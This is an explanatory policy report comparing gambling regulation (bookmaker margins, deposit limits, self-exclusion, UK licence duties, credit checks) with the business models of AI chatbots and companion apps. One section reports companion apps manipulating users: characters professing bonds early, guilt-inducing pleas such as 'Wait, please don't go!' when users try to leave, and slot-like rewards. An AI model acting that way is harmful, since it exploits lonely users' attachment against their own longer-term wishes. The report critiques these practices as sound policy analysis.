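# What gambling regulation teaches about AI products that profit from users' weaknesses

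## How gambling companies and companion apps earn money from users' weaknesses

Gambling regulation is the body of laws, licences and inspections that governs companies taking bets from the public. These companies, called operators, can earn far more from a customer who has lost control than from one who bets occasionally for fun, and lawmakers, regulators and courts have spent decades working out what an operator owes that customer. Chatbots now raise a similar question, as do companion apps, which are AI products sold mainly as a friend, partner or confidant. Companion apps raise it because some of their providers also earn more when a user finds it hard to stop. How far the comparison goes depends a good deal on how each business gets paid.

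### What an operator earns from a bet

A bookmaker takes bets on uncertain events such as football matches and sets the odds, which determine how much a winning bet pays. It makes money by setting odds slightly worse than fair for the bettor. *US Taxation of Gambling Winnings and Incentives to Bet* describes the standard American wager, in which a bettor puts down $110 to win $100 on a game the bookmaker has handicapped to be roughly even. If two bettors back opposite sides, the bookmaker collects $220, pays the winner $210 and keeps $10, about 4.5% of the stakes. A bettor has to be right 52.4% of the time to break even.

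Bookmakers keep a larger share of the money wagered on complicated bets. A parlay combines several predictions into one bet that pays only if all of them come true, and the bookmaker's margins compound. A bookmaker that keeps 4.5% on each of four independent predictions keeps about 17% of the four combined. *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?* (Brown, Grasley and Guido, 2025) puts the average share that American bookmakers kept in 2023 at 9% and cites anecdotal figures of 20% to 30% for parlays. In the few states that publish separate numbers, parlays bring in 60% to 75% of bookmakers' revenue from 25% to 35% of the money wagered, according to Stanford IFDM's policy brief *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026).

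An online casino offers games of chance that are set up to favour the casino. If a slot game pays back an average of 95 pence for every pound staked, the casino earns an average of 5 pence from a £1 spin and £10 from two hundred of them. Any one player may finish ahead, but over millions of spins the casino's share settles close to 5%, so its income depends on how often people play and how much they stake. According to the Gambling Commission, the British regulator, the largest online operators in Great Britain took £1.55 billion from 26.8 billion bets and spins between January and March 2026. That is an average of just under 6 pence each.

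The £1.55 billion is gross gambling yield, which the Gambling Commission's *Regulatory returns guidance* defines as total stakes, plus any other money the operator receives directly from the gambling, minus total winnings. This is before the operator's own costs. A customer who stakes £100 over a month and wins £20 adds £80 to the yield. If the operator then returns a tenth of those losses under a loyalty deal, the yield is still £80, because the regulator counts the £8 as a cost. Yield is therefore well above profit. *UK gambling yield up 4% to £17.5bn* (Evans, 2026) reports that yield across Great Britain, including lotteries, was £17.5 billion in the year to March 2026. Online slots supplied £4.8 billion of that, twice as much as online betting.

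### Which weaknesses raise the yield

Yield goes up when customers stake more or accept worse odds, and people do both for reasons they may later regret, including misjudgement. Brown and colleagues compared the predictions of 444 frequent sports bettors in the United States with the results from their linked betting accounts. The average participant expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents of every dollar wagered. A tenth of them overestimated their returns by more than 20 cents on the dollar. The error was much larger among people who bet on parlays, so customers have the least understanding of the bets that earn bookmakers the most. The participants were better educated than typical weekly bettors and less biased on survey measures, which suggests that the wider population misjudges the odds by more.

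Impulse also plays a part, because a bettor with a phone can act on an urge at any hour. Mobile platforms accounted for 94% of American sports betting revenue in 2023. To measure the problem, Brown and colleagues offered participants a bonus for betting less in future and asked how much the offer was worth to them. Someone with full self-control would value it only at the amount they expected it to pay. Participants valued it 12% more than that, and a fifth of them said they bet too much. Stanford IFDM estimates the effect of impulse at 0.7 cents per dollar wagered, much less than the roughly 7 cents for overoptimism.

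Loss-chasing is the habit of continuing or increasing gambling to win back lost money. A disappointing purchase usually discourages the next one, but a gambler who chases treats a loss as a reason to bet again. According to *Winning and losing in online gambling*, chasing is widely regarded as a defining feature of gambling disorder, the psychiatric diagnosis for gambling addiction. *An Empirical Attempt to Operationalize Chasing Losses in Gambling* cites a survey of 10,838 Australian internet gamblers in which those who reported chasing spent more time and money than those who said earlier losses did not affect them. This is consistent with chasing increasing spending, though heavy gamblers also have more losses to chase.

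Gambling disorder affects an estimated 0.4% to 1% of people. Regulators usually use a broader category, problem gambling, which means gambling that damages a person's family life, personal life or other pursuits. Researchers most often measure it with the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a questionnaire with nine questions, such as whether the person has bet more than they could afford to lose. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more conventionally counts as problem gambling. In the Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain (Annual Report 2025)*, which drew on 20,775 adults, 2.4% scored 8 or more, 3.5% scored 3 to 7, and 7.8% scored 1 or 2.

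These numbers depend heavily on the survey method. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *High Stakes* (2023), the British government's plan for reforming gambling law, estimated that around 300,000 people were experiencing problem gambling, while 2.4% of the adult population would be more than a million. The newer survey asks people to respond online where they can, and the Gambling Commission warns against comparing its results with those of older surveys, so the gap is not evidence of a surge. This difficulty affects any estimate of how much revenue comes from problem gamblers.

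### How chatbots and companion apps earn money

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: consumer subscriptions, advertising, services for businesses, and usage-based fees from developers. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and advertising helps fund its free version. In early December 2026, OpenAI's finance chief put advertising revenue at $3 billion a year, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). However, the $3 billion figure is scaled up from a period that included a shopping peak.

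Companies gain more from long use under some of these arrangements than under others. Every reply uses computing power that the provider has to pay for, while a subscriber on a flat fee pays the same however much they use the chatbot. Heavy use by that subscriber therefore helps the provider only if it makes them less likely to cancel or more likely to move to a more expensive plan. Advertising rewards long use more directly, because a longer conversation has room for more adverts. In-app purchases come closest to gambling, because there is no natural limit on how much one user can spend. High usage figures may also help a young, loss-making company attract investors, which makes long use valuable to it even before it produces any sales.

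Companion apps mix these methods. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five of the most popular in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. All five sold subscriptions and used an in-app currency, virtual money that makes it harder to keep track of real spending. HiWaifu showed a full-screen video advert every time the user opened a chat. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users some currency the first time they opened the app each day, and Linky placed this reward on the page that advertised its subscription. Linky also had slot-machine mini-games and a game in which users spent the currency to draw cards of varying rarity. The researchers used each app briefly, as a new customer would, so they could not record how much real users spend or how they respond over months.

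Daily rewards are an example of engagement optimisation, which means designing or training a product to increase how long or how often people use it. Providers can optimise the conversation itself as well as the screens around it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot, explicitly optimised it for engagement. The practice can be harmless, as when a language course brings students back every day and they signed up hoping it would. According to Knox and colleagues, the problem is with products that serve a person's immediate desire against that person's own longer-term wishes, which they compare to handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to give up smoking.

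Several weaknesses can prolong use of a companion app, most obviously loneliness. Replika gained more users in April 2020, when the pandemic had shut people in their homes, than in any earlier month, with half a million downloads. Users can also become attached quickly, and the five apps encouraged this. Rauh and colleagues found characters professing a bond with the user almost from the first exchange. People enjoy flattery, and a chatbot can praise and agree with them at any hour. Users may feel guilty about leaving, too. Replika users have described shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting or neglecting their account, according to Knox and colleagues. When Rauh's team typed that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, most of the apps replied with expressions of sadness or asked for a reason, and Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!" These were single messages,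 and it would take experiments to find out whether such replies keep people from leaving.

Some providers have set limits for themselves. OpenAI says its system helps keep adverts out of emotionally vulnerable conversations, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported. This gives users some protection from sales pitches when they are distressed, but it does not change the provider's interest in how much people use the product overall.

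### Overuse and income that depends on it

Almost any popular product has some customers who overuse it, so it matters more how much income the company would lose if they stopped. For example, a chatbot company with 10,000 subscribers who each pay £10 a month would lose 2% of its revenue if the 200 who are harmed by overuse cancelled. A casino with 10,000 customers might have 9,800 who lose £10 a month and 200 harmed customers who lose £1,000. Without those 200, its revenue would fall by two thirds. The share of harmed customers is the same in both, but the chatbot company can afford to help them, while the casino would give up most of its revenue by doing so.

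In the data used in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, the top 1% of customers supplied 37.4% of British online operators' revenue, though a heavy spender may be rich and unharmed. People disagree about whether any companion app resembles a casino, and the answer affects how much anyone should trust a provider's voluntary promises.

### Licences and the duty of care

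Companies generally need a licence to offer gambling. In Great Britain, the Gambling Commission, set up by the Gambling Act 2005, issues these licences. Their conditions include a requirement that operators identify customers at risk of harm and take action. If an operator breaches a condition, the Commission can fine it, impose further conditions, or suspend or revoke its licence, without which it cannot lawfully take bets from British customers. In its 2023 annual report, the Commission recorded £60.1 million in fines and settlements over one year from operators that had failed to protect their customers, more than double the previous year's total. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport wrote in the same year that operators had too often stepped in late or not at all.

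Licensing also covers only what the law classes as gambling. The 2005 Act excludes spread betting, in which the size of a win or loss depends on how far the result is from the bookmaker's forecast. Legal 500's *Country Comparative Guides 2025* (2025) explains that spread betting counts as a financial product and is overseen by the financial regulator. By contrast, a company can usually release a companion app without a regulator's permission, so there is no licence to suspend if the app harms people. General law, such as consumer protection, still applies.

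A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to users. It can come from a licence, a statute or negligence law, and the source determines who can enforce it. When a man gambles away his wages every payday and the operator's records show the pattern, a regulator can punish the operator if the duty comes from its licence, but the breach does not by itself entitle him to his money back. A statute, which is a law passed by a legislature, can place the duty on every company of a certain kind, licensed or not, and can let a regulator, public prosecutors or the people harmed enforce it. Under negligence law, which developed mainly through judges' decisions, the man would have to sue and persuade a court that the operator owed him a duty of care, that it fell short of what a reasonable company would have done, and that this failure caused his loss. Someone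 harmed by a companion app usually has no licence condition to rely on, which leaves statute and negligence law.

People disagree about who should prevent the harm. Some would leave it to users, who can limit how much money or time they spend and can ask a company to shut them out. Others would make the company find and protect the users at risk, since it has records of what they do. A third group wants lawmakers to limit the product for every user, so that nobody has to work out who is vulnerable. A fourth would rely on the courts, where people who have been harmed can claim compensation, and the prospect of paying it gives companies a reason to change what they sell.

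## The view that users should set their own limits

Most people who gamble come to no serious harm, and supporters of this view think the law should leave them free to decide how to spend their money. In the Gambling Commission's survey, about 86% of British adults either did not gamble or scored zero on the Problem Gambling Severity Index. A compulsory cap on spending would therefore restrict many people who have nothing to gain from it. Supporters would rather explain the risks to every customer and offer tools to those who want help limiting their gambling.

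The best-known version of this argument is the Reno model, which Alex Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer set out in *A science-based framework for responsible gambling* (2004). They argued that the final decision to gamble belongs to the individual, who needs enough information to make it well. They wanted operators, health services, community groups and governments to work together to reduce harm, and they left governments with final responsibility for consumer protection laws. The model therefore allows a good deal of regulation, as long as the customer still makes the choice.

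The British gambling industry took up the same idea. In 2014 William Hill, Ladbrokes, Coral and Paddy Power, then four of Britain's largest gambling companies, formed the Senet Group in response to public concern about gambling and its advertising. A year later the group launched a campaign with the slogan "When the fun stops, stop" and tips on responsible gambling. According to *When the Fun Stops, Stop*, an analysis of the campaign, the group said the slogan would highlight the warning signs of problem gambling and "the benefits of staying in control".

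Critics think this asks too little of companies and governments. Hancock and Smith (2017), in *Critiquing the Reno Model I-IV International Influence on Regulators and Governments (2004–2015)*, argue that the model puts responsibility for harm on individuals and gives governments a justification for weak regulation. Its founders reply that critics have misread what they meant by individual responsibility, and that the model is one public health strategy among many. In *Responsible Gambling* (Blaszczynski, Collins and colleagues, 2011), all three founders and other researchers acknowledged a lack of evidence, writing that many programmes rested only on "general considerations and impressions". Researchers have since run several large trials, some on real gambling websites.

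### How the tools work

A deposit limit caps how much a customer can pay into a gambling account in a day, a week or a month. Someone who sets a weekly limit of £50 and loses the full £50 by Tuesday cannot pay in any more until the next week, unless they raise the limit. The tool relies on people choosing more sensibly before they start gambling than during a losing run.

British operators have had to promote these limits more actively since 31 October 2025. The Gambling Commission's *New deposit limit rules provide clarity for consumers* (2025) lists the changes. Operators must prompt customers to set a financial limit before their first deposit, link to the tool from the homepage and deposit pages, and remind customers every six months to review their spending. Customers type in their own amount instead of picking from a menu.

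The Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards* sets out the full rules. Operators must present setting a limit as the default, so customers who do not want one have to decline it. Reductions take effect immediately, but to raise a limit, customers must wait at least 24 hours and then confirm the increase. If someone sets limits of £10 a day and £100 a week, the stricter daily limit applies, so they can deposit at most £70 in a week.

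Since 30 September 2026, operators have also had to offer a limit on gross deposits, which are counted without subtracting withdrawals, according to the Gambling Commission's *Implementation extension for new deposit limit requirements* (2026). A customer with a gross limit of £100 who deposits £100 and then withdraws £60 cannot deposit again until the period ends, whereas a net limit would allow another £60. Each limit covers only one operator, so a customer who reaches it can keep depositing with another. The Commission has decided against limits that work across operators for now, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Gambling Commission consultation response*.

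Time reminders, which British operators call reality checks, interrupt play at intervals to show customers how long they have been gambling. Some sites also let people limit their time, but in Australian research summarised in CQU's *Setting limits makes a difference, but gamblers need more prompts to opt-in*, only 22% of participants used a time limit, making it the least popular of the limits on offer. Warning messages require even less from customers, who can read them and carry on.

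Self-exclusion is the most drastic tool, because the customer asks to be barred altogether for a set period. Barring yourself from one site does little when dozens of others are open, so Britain has a register called GAMSTOP. A customer signs up once, and all participating companies have to turn them away. According to the Gambling Commission's *Blog posts*, GAMSTOP was extended to telephone and email betting in April 2024.

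### Whether prompts to set limits reduce losses

The clearest test was on a gambling website run by a publicly governed company in Finland's Åland Islands. In *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) followed 4,328 new customers who mainly played online slots. The website randomly assigned customers to four groups. Three groups saw a prompt to set a deposit limit, either during registration, just before their first deposit or just after it, and the fourth saw no prompt. Customers who saw the prompt could choose any amount or decline.

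The prompts greatly increased the use of limits. Only 6.5% of customers set one without a prompt, compared with 45% of those prompted during registration, 39% of those prompted before depositing and 22% of those prompted afterwards. However, over the next 90 days the prompted customers were just as likely to lose money as the others. The researchers found no detectable difference in how much they lost, even among the most active tenth of customers, who had the most to gain from a working limit.

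One reason may be that many customers would have stopped early anyway. More than a quarter never came back after their first day, and the median customer gambled on only three days. Also, in the prompted groups, between 29% and 39% of those who set a limit later raised or removed it, and these customers lost more than people who had never set one.

The same trial also shows why comparing people who use a tool with people who do not is misleading. Among customers who saw no prompt, those who sought out and set a limit lost more than those who did not, probably because people who were already gambling heavily were more likely to look for one. The comparison can also make limits look more effective than they are, since people who have resolved to cut back may set a limit but would have spent less even without one.

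In a more encouraging Australian study, *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, Heirene and Gainsbury worked with four betting sites, which sent messages about deposit limits to randomly chosen customers. Among the 26,560 regular bettors analysed, 0.71% of those who received a message set a limit within five days, compared with 0.08% of those who did not. A few months earlier, an Australian rule had required these customers to set a limit or opt out, and they had opted out, so they were hard to persuade.

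The people who set limits then reduced their average bets and losses more than other customers did. But this second comparison was between 153 people who chose to set a limit and 153 who did not, so it has the problem just described. The reductions were clear only among people who had been betting low or moderate amounts, and there were too few heavy bettors to tell whether limits helped them. The researchers also could not see whether anyone had moved their betting to another site. Even if limits caused the whole reduction, a message that persuades fewer than one customer in a hundred will do little to reduce total losses.

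Better design can change the limits people choose. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Applying behavioural insights to design better safer gambling tools* (2021) tested the menus that operators used to offer, which often listed very high amounts. Customers set limits nearly 50% lower on average when the menu left out the high amounts, which supports the British switch to an empty box. These customers also seemed to deposit less over the next 30 days, but the team cautioned that confirming this would take a larger sample than its roughly 1,700 customers.

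In a later trial, about 24,000 customers of the bookmaker bet365 were invited to set a limit, and 861 did. The Behavioural Insights Team asked some of them to write down why they wanted a limit, or to write advice to another player, and later reminded them of what they had written. These customers set limits averaging around £2,400, compared with £3,000 for the standard design. But fewer people completed the process, and the amounts deposited over 30 days did not differ between the groups. Most people could lose a lot of money before reaching limits this high.

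Estimates of how many people use limits vary with the method. In company records, 1.2% of customers on one betting website used them voluntarily, according to Ivanova and colleagues, as did 1.3% in a study of almost 50,000 gamblers cited in *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*. Figures from surveys are higher. Heirene and Gainsbury cite one in which 9% of British gamblers reported setting limits and another in which 24.5% of Australian online bettors had done so at some point. In the research that CQU summarised, 45.6% of people with more serious gambling problems had set at least one limit. Supporters can fairly cite this last figure as a sign that the tools reach some of those who need them most, though these people had serious problems despite having a limit.

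Defaults seem to get more people to set limits than persuasion does. When Australia began requiring online bettors to set a limit or opt out, the number setting one on a single site rose from 4 to 187 a month, according to the University of Sydney's *Voluntary betting controls are a bad gamble* (2021). Bettors could still choose, which a compulsory limit would not allow. But such an increase may not be a success, because in the Finnish trial the number of limits also rose sharply and losses did not change.

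### Whether warning messages change betting

The Senet Group's slogan, "When the fun stops, stop", has done badly in experiments. Philip Newall and colleagues ran three of them, in which British gamblers could bet real money on football or virtual roulette and some saw a version of the slogan. In the first, people who saw it placed 41.3% of the bets available to them, compared with 37.8% for those who did not, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second, people who saw a yellow version bet about 3.6% more of the available money, although the margin of error included zero. The third found no credible difference. These figures come from *What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm*, a review of the evidence.

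Newall (2020) noted that the strongest effect in each experiment was toward more gambling. Only one of the results was even borderline, so this is weak evidence that the slogan backfired, but reasonable evidence that it did not immediately reduce betting. Most of the industry replaced the slogan in October 2021 with "Take time to think". In *Evaluation of the "take time to think" safer gambling message*, Newall, Hayes and colleagues tested the new slogan on 2,305 online gamblers playing roulette. It had no credible effect on how much they bet, how fast they played, how many spins they made or whether they clicked for help, even when it popped up right before the game.

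Supporters of informed choice can reasonably reply that neither slogan contains any information. The American bettors' main mistake in Brown and colleagues' study was overestimating their returns, and "When the fun stops, stop" would not have corrected that. A message showing customers their actual losses might do better, and these experiments do not rule that out.

More informative messages have had some success, at least in changing people's intentions. Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues (2025), in *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial*, showed 4,532 British gamblers a mock gambling website with one of three messages about safer gambling tools, or with none. The two messages that presented the tools as something for everyone raised the average stated likelihood of taking a protective step in the next three months from 21.1% to about 24.5%. The increase came from people with no sign of a gambling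 problem. Among those who scored at least 1 on a short version of the severity index, none of the messages made a significant difference, though this group was already more inclined to act.

The messages also discouraged some people from playing. About 8% of participants who saw no message closed the site without choosing a game, compared with 14% to 17% of those who saw one. Those who did play staked about the same with or without a message. But the money was imaginary and the participants had come to fill in a survey, so leaving must have been easier for them than for someone who had opened a betting app to bet.

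### Who uses self-exclusion

Randomised trials of self-exclusion are hard to run because researchers cannot easily assign people to bar themselves from gambling. Studies of who uses it have had mixed results. *Nudging Online Gamblers to Withdraw Money* cites research at a Swedish treatment clinic where many patients with gambling problems had excluded themselves at some point, so the tool does reach people in serious trouble. These patients still needed treatment, but the research cannot show how often self-exclusion works, because people who needed nothing more would not have been at the clinic.

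The interview study *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences* describes why these tools don't help some gamblers. Lower-risk gamblers already feel in control and see no need for them. Higher-risk gamblers may not want to stop, or may get round a limit or an exclusion by opening another account. A shared register makes this workaround harder, which is an advantage over a deposit limit with one company. But it still depends on the person recognising the problem and acting on it, and Bokobza and colleagues report that around four in ten of the people most in need of support do not seek any.

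### Parental controls for chatbots

The argument for individual choice has carried over to AI, but much of the AI debate concerns children, so the person choosing is often a parent. Ambrose (2026) argues for parental choice in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. She says that a feature that harms one child may be valuable to another, and that parents are better placed than legislators to tell the difference. She wants providers to offer controls over time, content, rewards and flattery, and policymakers to encourage digital literacy, including teaching children to identify trustworthy sources. She opposes bans and rejects comparisons with cigarettes, arguing that research does not show chatbots causing harm on a similar scale.

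Ambrose disagrees with the gambling industry about warnings. She expects most users to ignore mandatory labels, as they do cookie banners, and the slogan experiments partly support this. She also opposes time limits set by law, partly because children can get round them with a second account. But she concedes that random tokens and daily log-in rewards exploit children's inability to see that a product is manipulating them, and she would require providers to give parents control over such features.

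A bill before the US Congress would turn some of this into law. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026), children under 13 could use chatbots only through family accounts, which would start on the most protective settings. Parents could switch off rewards and notifications, block payments and limit time. Ambrose likes the emphasis on parents but objects to the mandatory time limits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to the whole approach. It argues in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026) that families supervise their children in different ways and that the bill would impose a single system of monitoring on all of them.

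None of this is much help to an adult who lives alone and talks to a companion app all night. Adults can set their own limits, but the evidence on how many gamblers do so applies directly here. A spending cap, the most familiar gambling tool, also works poorly here because it does not restrain someone on a flat monthly subscription. That user would need a time limit, the kind Australian bettors liked least.

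### What the first companion laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor approved in October, relies mostly on notices. It applies to chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It excludes customer service bots, most simple voice assistants and video game characters that can talk only about the game. Providers must make clear that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and maintain a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

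The law adds duties toward users whom the provider knows to be minors. The provider must tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours during continuing conversations to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. These specific duties stop well short of a general duty of care.

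As the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it, an earlier draft of the bill would have required reminders for all users at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. It would also have made providers take reasonable steps to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals and features that encourage heavier use. The final law contains neither provision, so it does not require break reminders for adults or restrict engagement optimisation.

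New York's first companion law also sets a fixed schedule for reminders (General Business Law, section 1702). According to Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, the state requires companion providers to detect signs of crisis and refer users to human help.

A reminder every three hours is a mild measure. Teenagers can dismiss it, and one who talks to a companion for two and a half hours every evening would never see it. California is also unlikely to find out whether the reminders work. From July 2027 providers must report each year how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they follow on suicidal thoughts, but they do not have to report how long people use the product or whether anyone takes the suggested break.

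### Whether it helps to say that a chatbot is a machine

Frei and Sparzynski raise the more basic objection that notices can backfire. They cite research in which knowing that a chatbot was artificial made people, particularly socially anxious users, more trusting and more willing to disclose personal matters. This is plausible, since a person who fears being judged may find it easier to confide in a machine. People also respond emotionally to chatbots they know are artificial. Researchers call this the ELIZA effect, after a 1966 chatbot whose users credited it with empathy.

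A defender of informed choice can reply that confiding more is not in itself harmful. The notice exists to prevent deception, and a person who confides in a chatbot knowing what it is has made the kind of choice this view aims to protect. Ambrose points out that many young people talk privately to chatbots about their health, relationships or identity because they feel unable to talk about these things with people they know. Withholding the notice to keep them wary would leave them misinformed.

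Frei and Sparzynski would also keep notices, but they favour fuller ones, such as those in a North Carolina bill that would have providers explain that the companion is a statistical model without feelings such as love. They also suggest showing reminders only during emotional or intimate conversations, when the information is most relevant, and requiring chatbots to answer truthfully when users ask what they are.

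The reply succeeds on deception but is much weaker on emotional dependence, meaning reliance on a chatbot that a user finds hard to reduce even though it harms the rest of their life. Many people who depend on a companion app know that it is software, just as gamblers chasing their losses usually know that the casino has the edge.

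## The view that companies must identify and protect users at risk

Someone chasing losses at three in the morning is badly placed to decide when to stop. The gambling company has a record of every deposit and bet, so it may see the problem before the customer admits it. It also keeps the money the customer loses. Supporters of this view conclude that the company should act without waiting for the customer to set a limit or ask for help.

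Identifying and protecting users at risk need not interfere with people who gamble safely, because the company steps in only when it sees signs of harm. But the approach works only if the company can recognise those users and is willing to turn down their money. British regulators have tried to make operators willing to do so through detailed licence conditions, backed by fines.

### What the British licence requires

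In Britain this duty of care comes from the operator's licence. The Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction* sets out the conditions for online gambling, which require operators to identify customers at risk, act to protect them, and evaluate whether the action worked.

Operators must monitor each account from the day it opens, using at least seven kinds of indicator. The examples below come from the Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022).

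| Indicator | Example of a warning sign |
|---|---|
| Customer spend | Spending far more than other customers |
| Patterns of spend | Binges, or large deposits on payday |
| Time spent gambling | Longer sessions, or gambling overnight |
| Gambling behaviour | Chasing losses, or staking heavily after a big win |
| Contact from the customer | Asking for a bonus after losing |
| Use of gambling management tools | Repeated breaks, or a limit too high to matter |
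| Account indicators | Failed deposits, or several payment methods |

Many operators used to rely mainly on a deposit or loss threshold, which they often set far above what most people can spend on leisure. The longer list of warning signs should identify someone who loses modest sums but gambles all night.

The operator then has to match its response to the strength of the signs. Suppose a customer who normally deposits £20 on Saturdays starts depositing £200 after midnight several times a week. The operator might begin by showing her how much she has spent and encouraging her to set a limit. If nothing changes, an employee could phone her, and the operator could then require her to choose a limit. It could go further by imposing a limit or a break, and as a last resort it could close her account. If the signs are serious from the start, the operator should go straight to a strong response.

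Once an operator sees strong indicators of harm, it must stop marketing to the customer and prevent her from taking up new bonuses. It must also have automated processes that respond quickly, for example by blocking deposits until an employee reviews the account. The customer can contest an automated decision.

However, each operator defines for itself what counts as a strong indicator. This makes some sense, since a bookmaker and a slots site see different behaviour. But the company earning money from a customer's losses then decides how alarming they have to be before it stops sending her offers.

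In the third step, the operator compares the customer's gambling before and after it intervened, and does more if the risk remains. It must also test its overall approach and be able to show the Commission the results. The share of customers it contacts or restricts each year should at least match the published rate of problem gambling for the products it sells. An operator with 100,000 customers, selling products with a 3% rate, would have to contact or restrict at least 3,000 of them a year.

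This minimum identifies companies that do almost nothing, but it is a crude test. A pop-up encouraging someone to set a limit can count as an interaction, yet similar prompts had no detectable effect on losses in the Finnish trial. An operator could therefore contact the required number of people without helping many of them.

### How Sweden and the Netherlands differ

Sweden and the Netherlands also license operators, but they put the duty of care in statute. Sweden's Gambling Act of 2018 requires operators to protect customers from excessive gambling, monitor their behaviour continuously and help them cut down when there is reason to. Each operator describes in an action plan how it will do this, so operators decide much of the detail.

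Dutch rules are more specific about money. Since October 2024, operators have had to check that a customer can afford net deposits of more than €700 a month, or €300 for young adults, before accepting them. Unlike Britain's GAMSTOP, which takes only people who sign themselves up, the Dutch national exclusion register can include people against their will. An operator can ask the regulator to add a customer, who is then barred from every licensed site for six months.

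### Checks on customers' finances

Gambling records show how much a customer has lost, but a £2,000 loss may be trivial to one person and two months' rent to another. Britain has therefore introduced one check on customers' finances and approved a second.

The first is the financial vulnerability check, which operators have had to carry out since August 2024. It searches public records for signs of serious debt, such as bankruptcy orders and court judgments over unpaid bills. At first, it applied once a customer's net deposits (deposits minus withdrawals) reached £500 over 30 days. The Commission cut the threshold to £150 in February 2025, according to Focus Gaming News' *Financial checks caused no unintended consequences for most operators, Gambling Commission says*.

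Webster and Sutcliffe (2026), in *Financial vulnerability checks*, describe the first three months at the £500 threshold. Operators checked an average of 7% of active accounts, and 78% of the results came back within ten minutes. Most operators found the results useful, partly because customers would not have volunteered the information. But the check finds only people whose debts have already led to a court judgment or formal insolvency, so it would miss someone who has fallen behind on their mortgage.

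The second check, the financial risk assessment, is meant to fill this gap with data from credit reference agencies, the companies that lenders use to judge borrowers. The operator would receive an overall assessment and four pieces of information: whether the customer has defaulted on a debt, has several accounts in arrears, has significant arrears, or is on a debt management plan. In July 2026 the Gambling Commission decided to introduce these assessments in stages. The thresholds in its *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026) apply to net deposits.

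| Stage | Customers aged 25 and over | Higher-risk groups, such as under-25s |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, largest operators only | Over £5,000 in 24 hours | Over £2,500 in 24 hours |
| Final stage | Over £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | Over £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

The Commission has not yet set the thresholds for the intermediate stages or given a starting date. Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups*, reported in November that the Commission had named the groups working on the details and would confirm the timetable for the first stage at the end of the year.

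A customer who passes a threshold, such as £1,000 in a day, can keep gambling while the agency checks for signs of financial difficulty. The assessment does not look at income. Fewer than 3% of accounts would need one at the final thresholds. In a pilot, the agencies could assess 97% of such customers without asking them for anything, compared with the 80% the government had expected. If 3% of accounts need an assessment and 3% of those assessments cannot be completed this way, about one customer in a thousand might have to show documents or share their banking data.

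The 97% is good evidence that the checks would be convenient, but it is little help in judging whether they would reduce harm, because operators took no action against any customer on the basis of the pilot results (Rhodes, 2026, *Financial risk assessments pilot*). Helen Rhodes, who leads the work at the Commission, also reports that customers in the pilot were two to four times as likely as comparable people to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted on a debt in the past year. As a group, the customers assessed therefore have more financial trouble than usual, though many of them may be solvent.

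They would also miss people who lose smaller amounts. Someone who deposits and loses £900 every month stays below £3,000 in 90 days, even if £900 is most of their monthly earnings. Rhodes replies in a later post, *Financial risk assessments update* (2026), that operators still have to monitor these customers using the seven indicators, and that credit data is too sensitive to share at lower levels of spending.

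### Objections to the credit checks

Many people would not want a betting company to know about their debts, and shops do not check a customer's credit file before selling them clothes. Rhodes answers that Parliament has long treated gambling differently because of the harm it can cause. The assessments will not affect credit scores, and operators will be forbidden to use the information commercially. Without that ban, a company could use signs of financial trouble to target offers. The ban is sensible, but to enforce it the Commission will have to look closely at how operators target their marketing.

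The industry has focused on the quality of the data. Evans (2026), in *Data inconsistences and 'self-harm on an immense scale'*, reported that lawyers and politicians raised this problem as soon as the Commission announced its decision. During the pilot, agencies gave operators different results without enough information to explain why, according to Racing Post's *Inconsistent results continue to plague Gambling Commission frictionless checks pilot*. The law firm Harris Hagan adds that a "green" rating meant different things at different agencies.

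Rhodes argues that where agencies disagree, the most likely reasons are that one has underestimated a customer's difficulties or that they update their records at different times. She also says that operators' current methods are even less consistent. Her explanation is reassuring for customers who fear that a company will wrongly label them as being in trouble, but it also means that someone with serious arrears could still pass a check meant to protect them.

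Operators in the pilot were also unsure "about the exact actions that might be proportionate" in response to a bad result, according to Racing Post's *Frictionless affordability checks pilot shows potential for 'confusion'*. The Commission is preparing guidance and has promised not to punish operators in the early stages for failing to act on an assessment.

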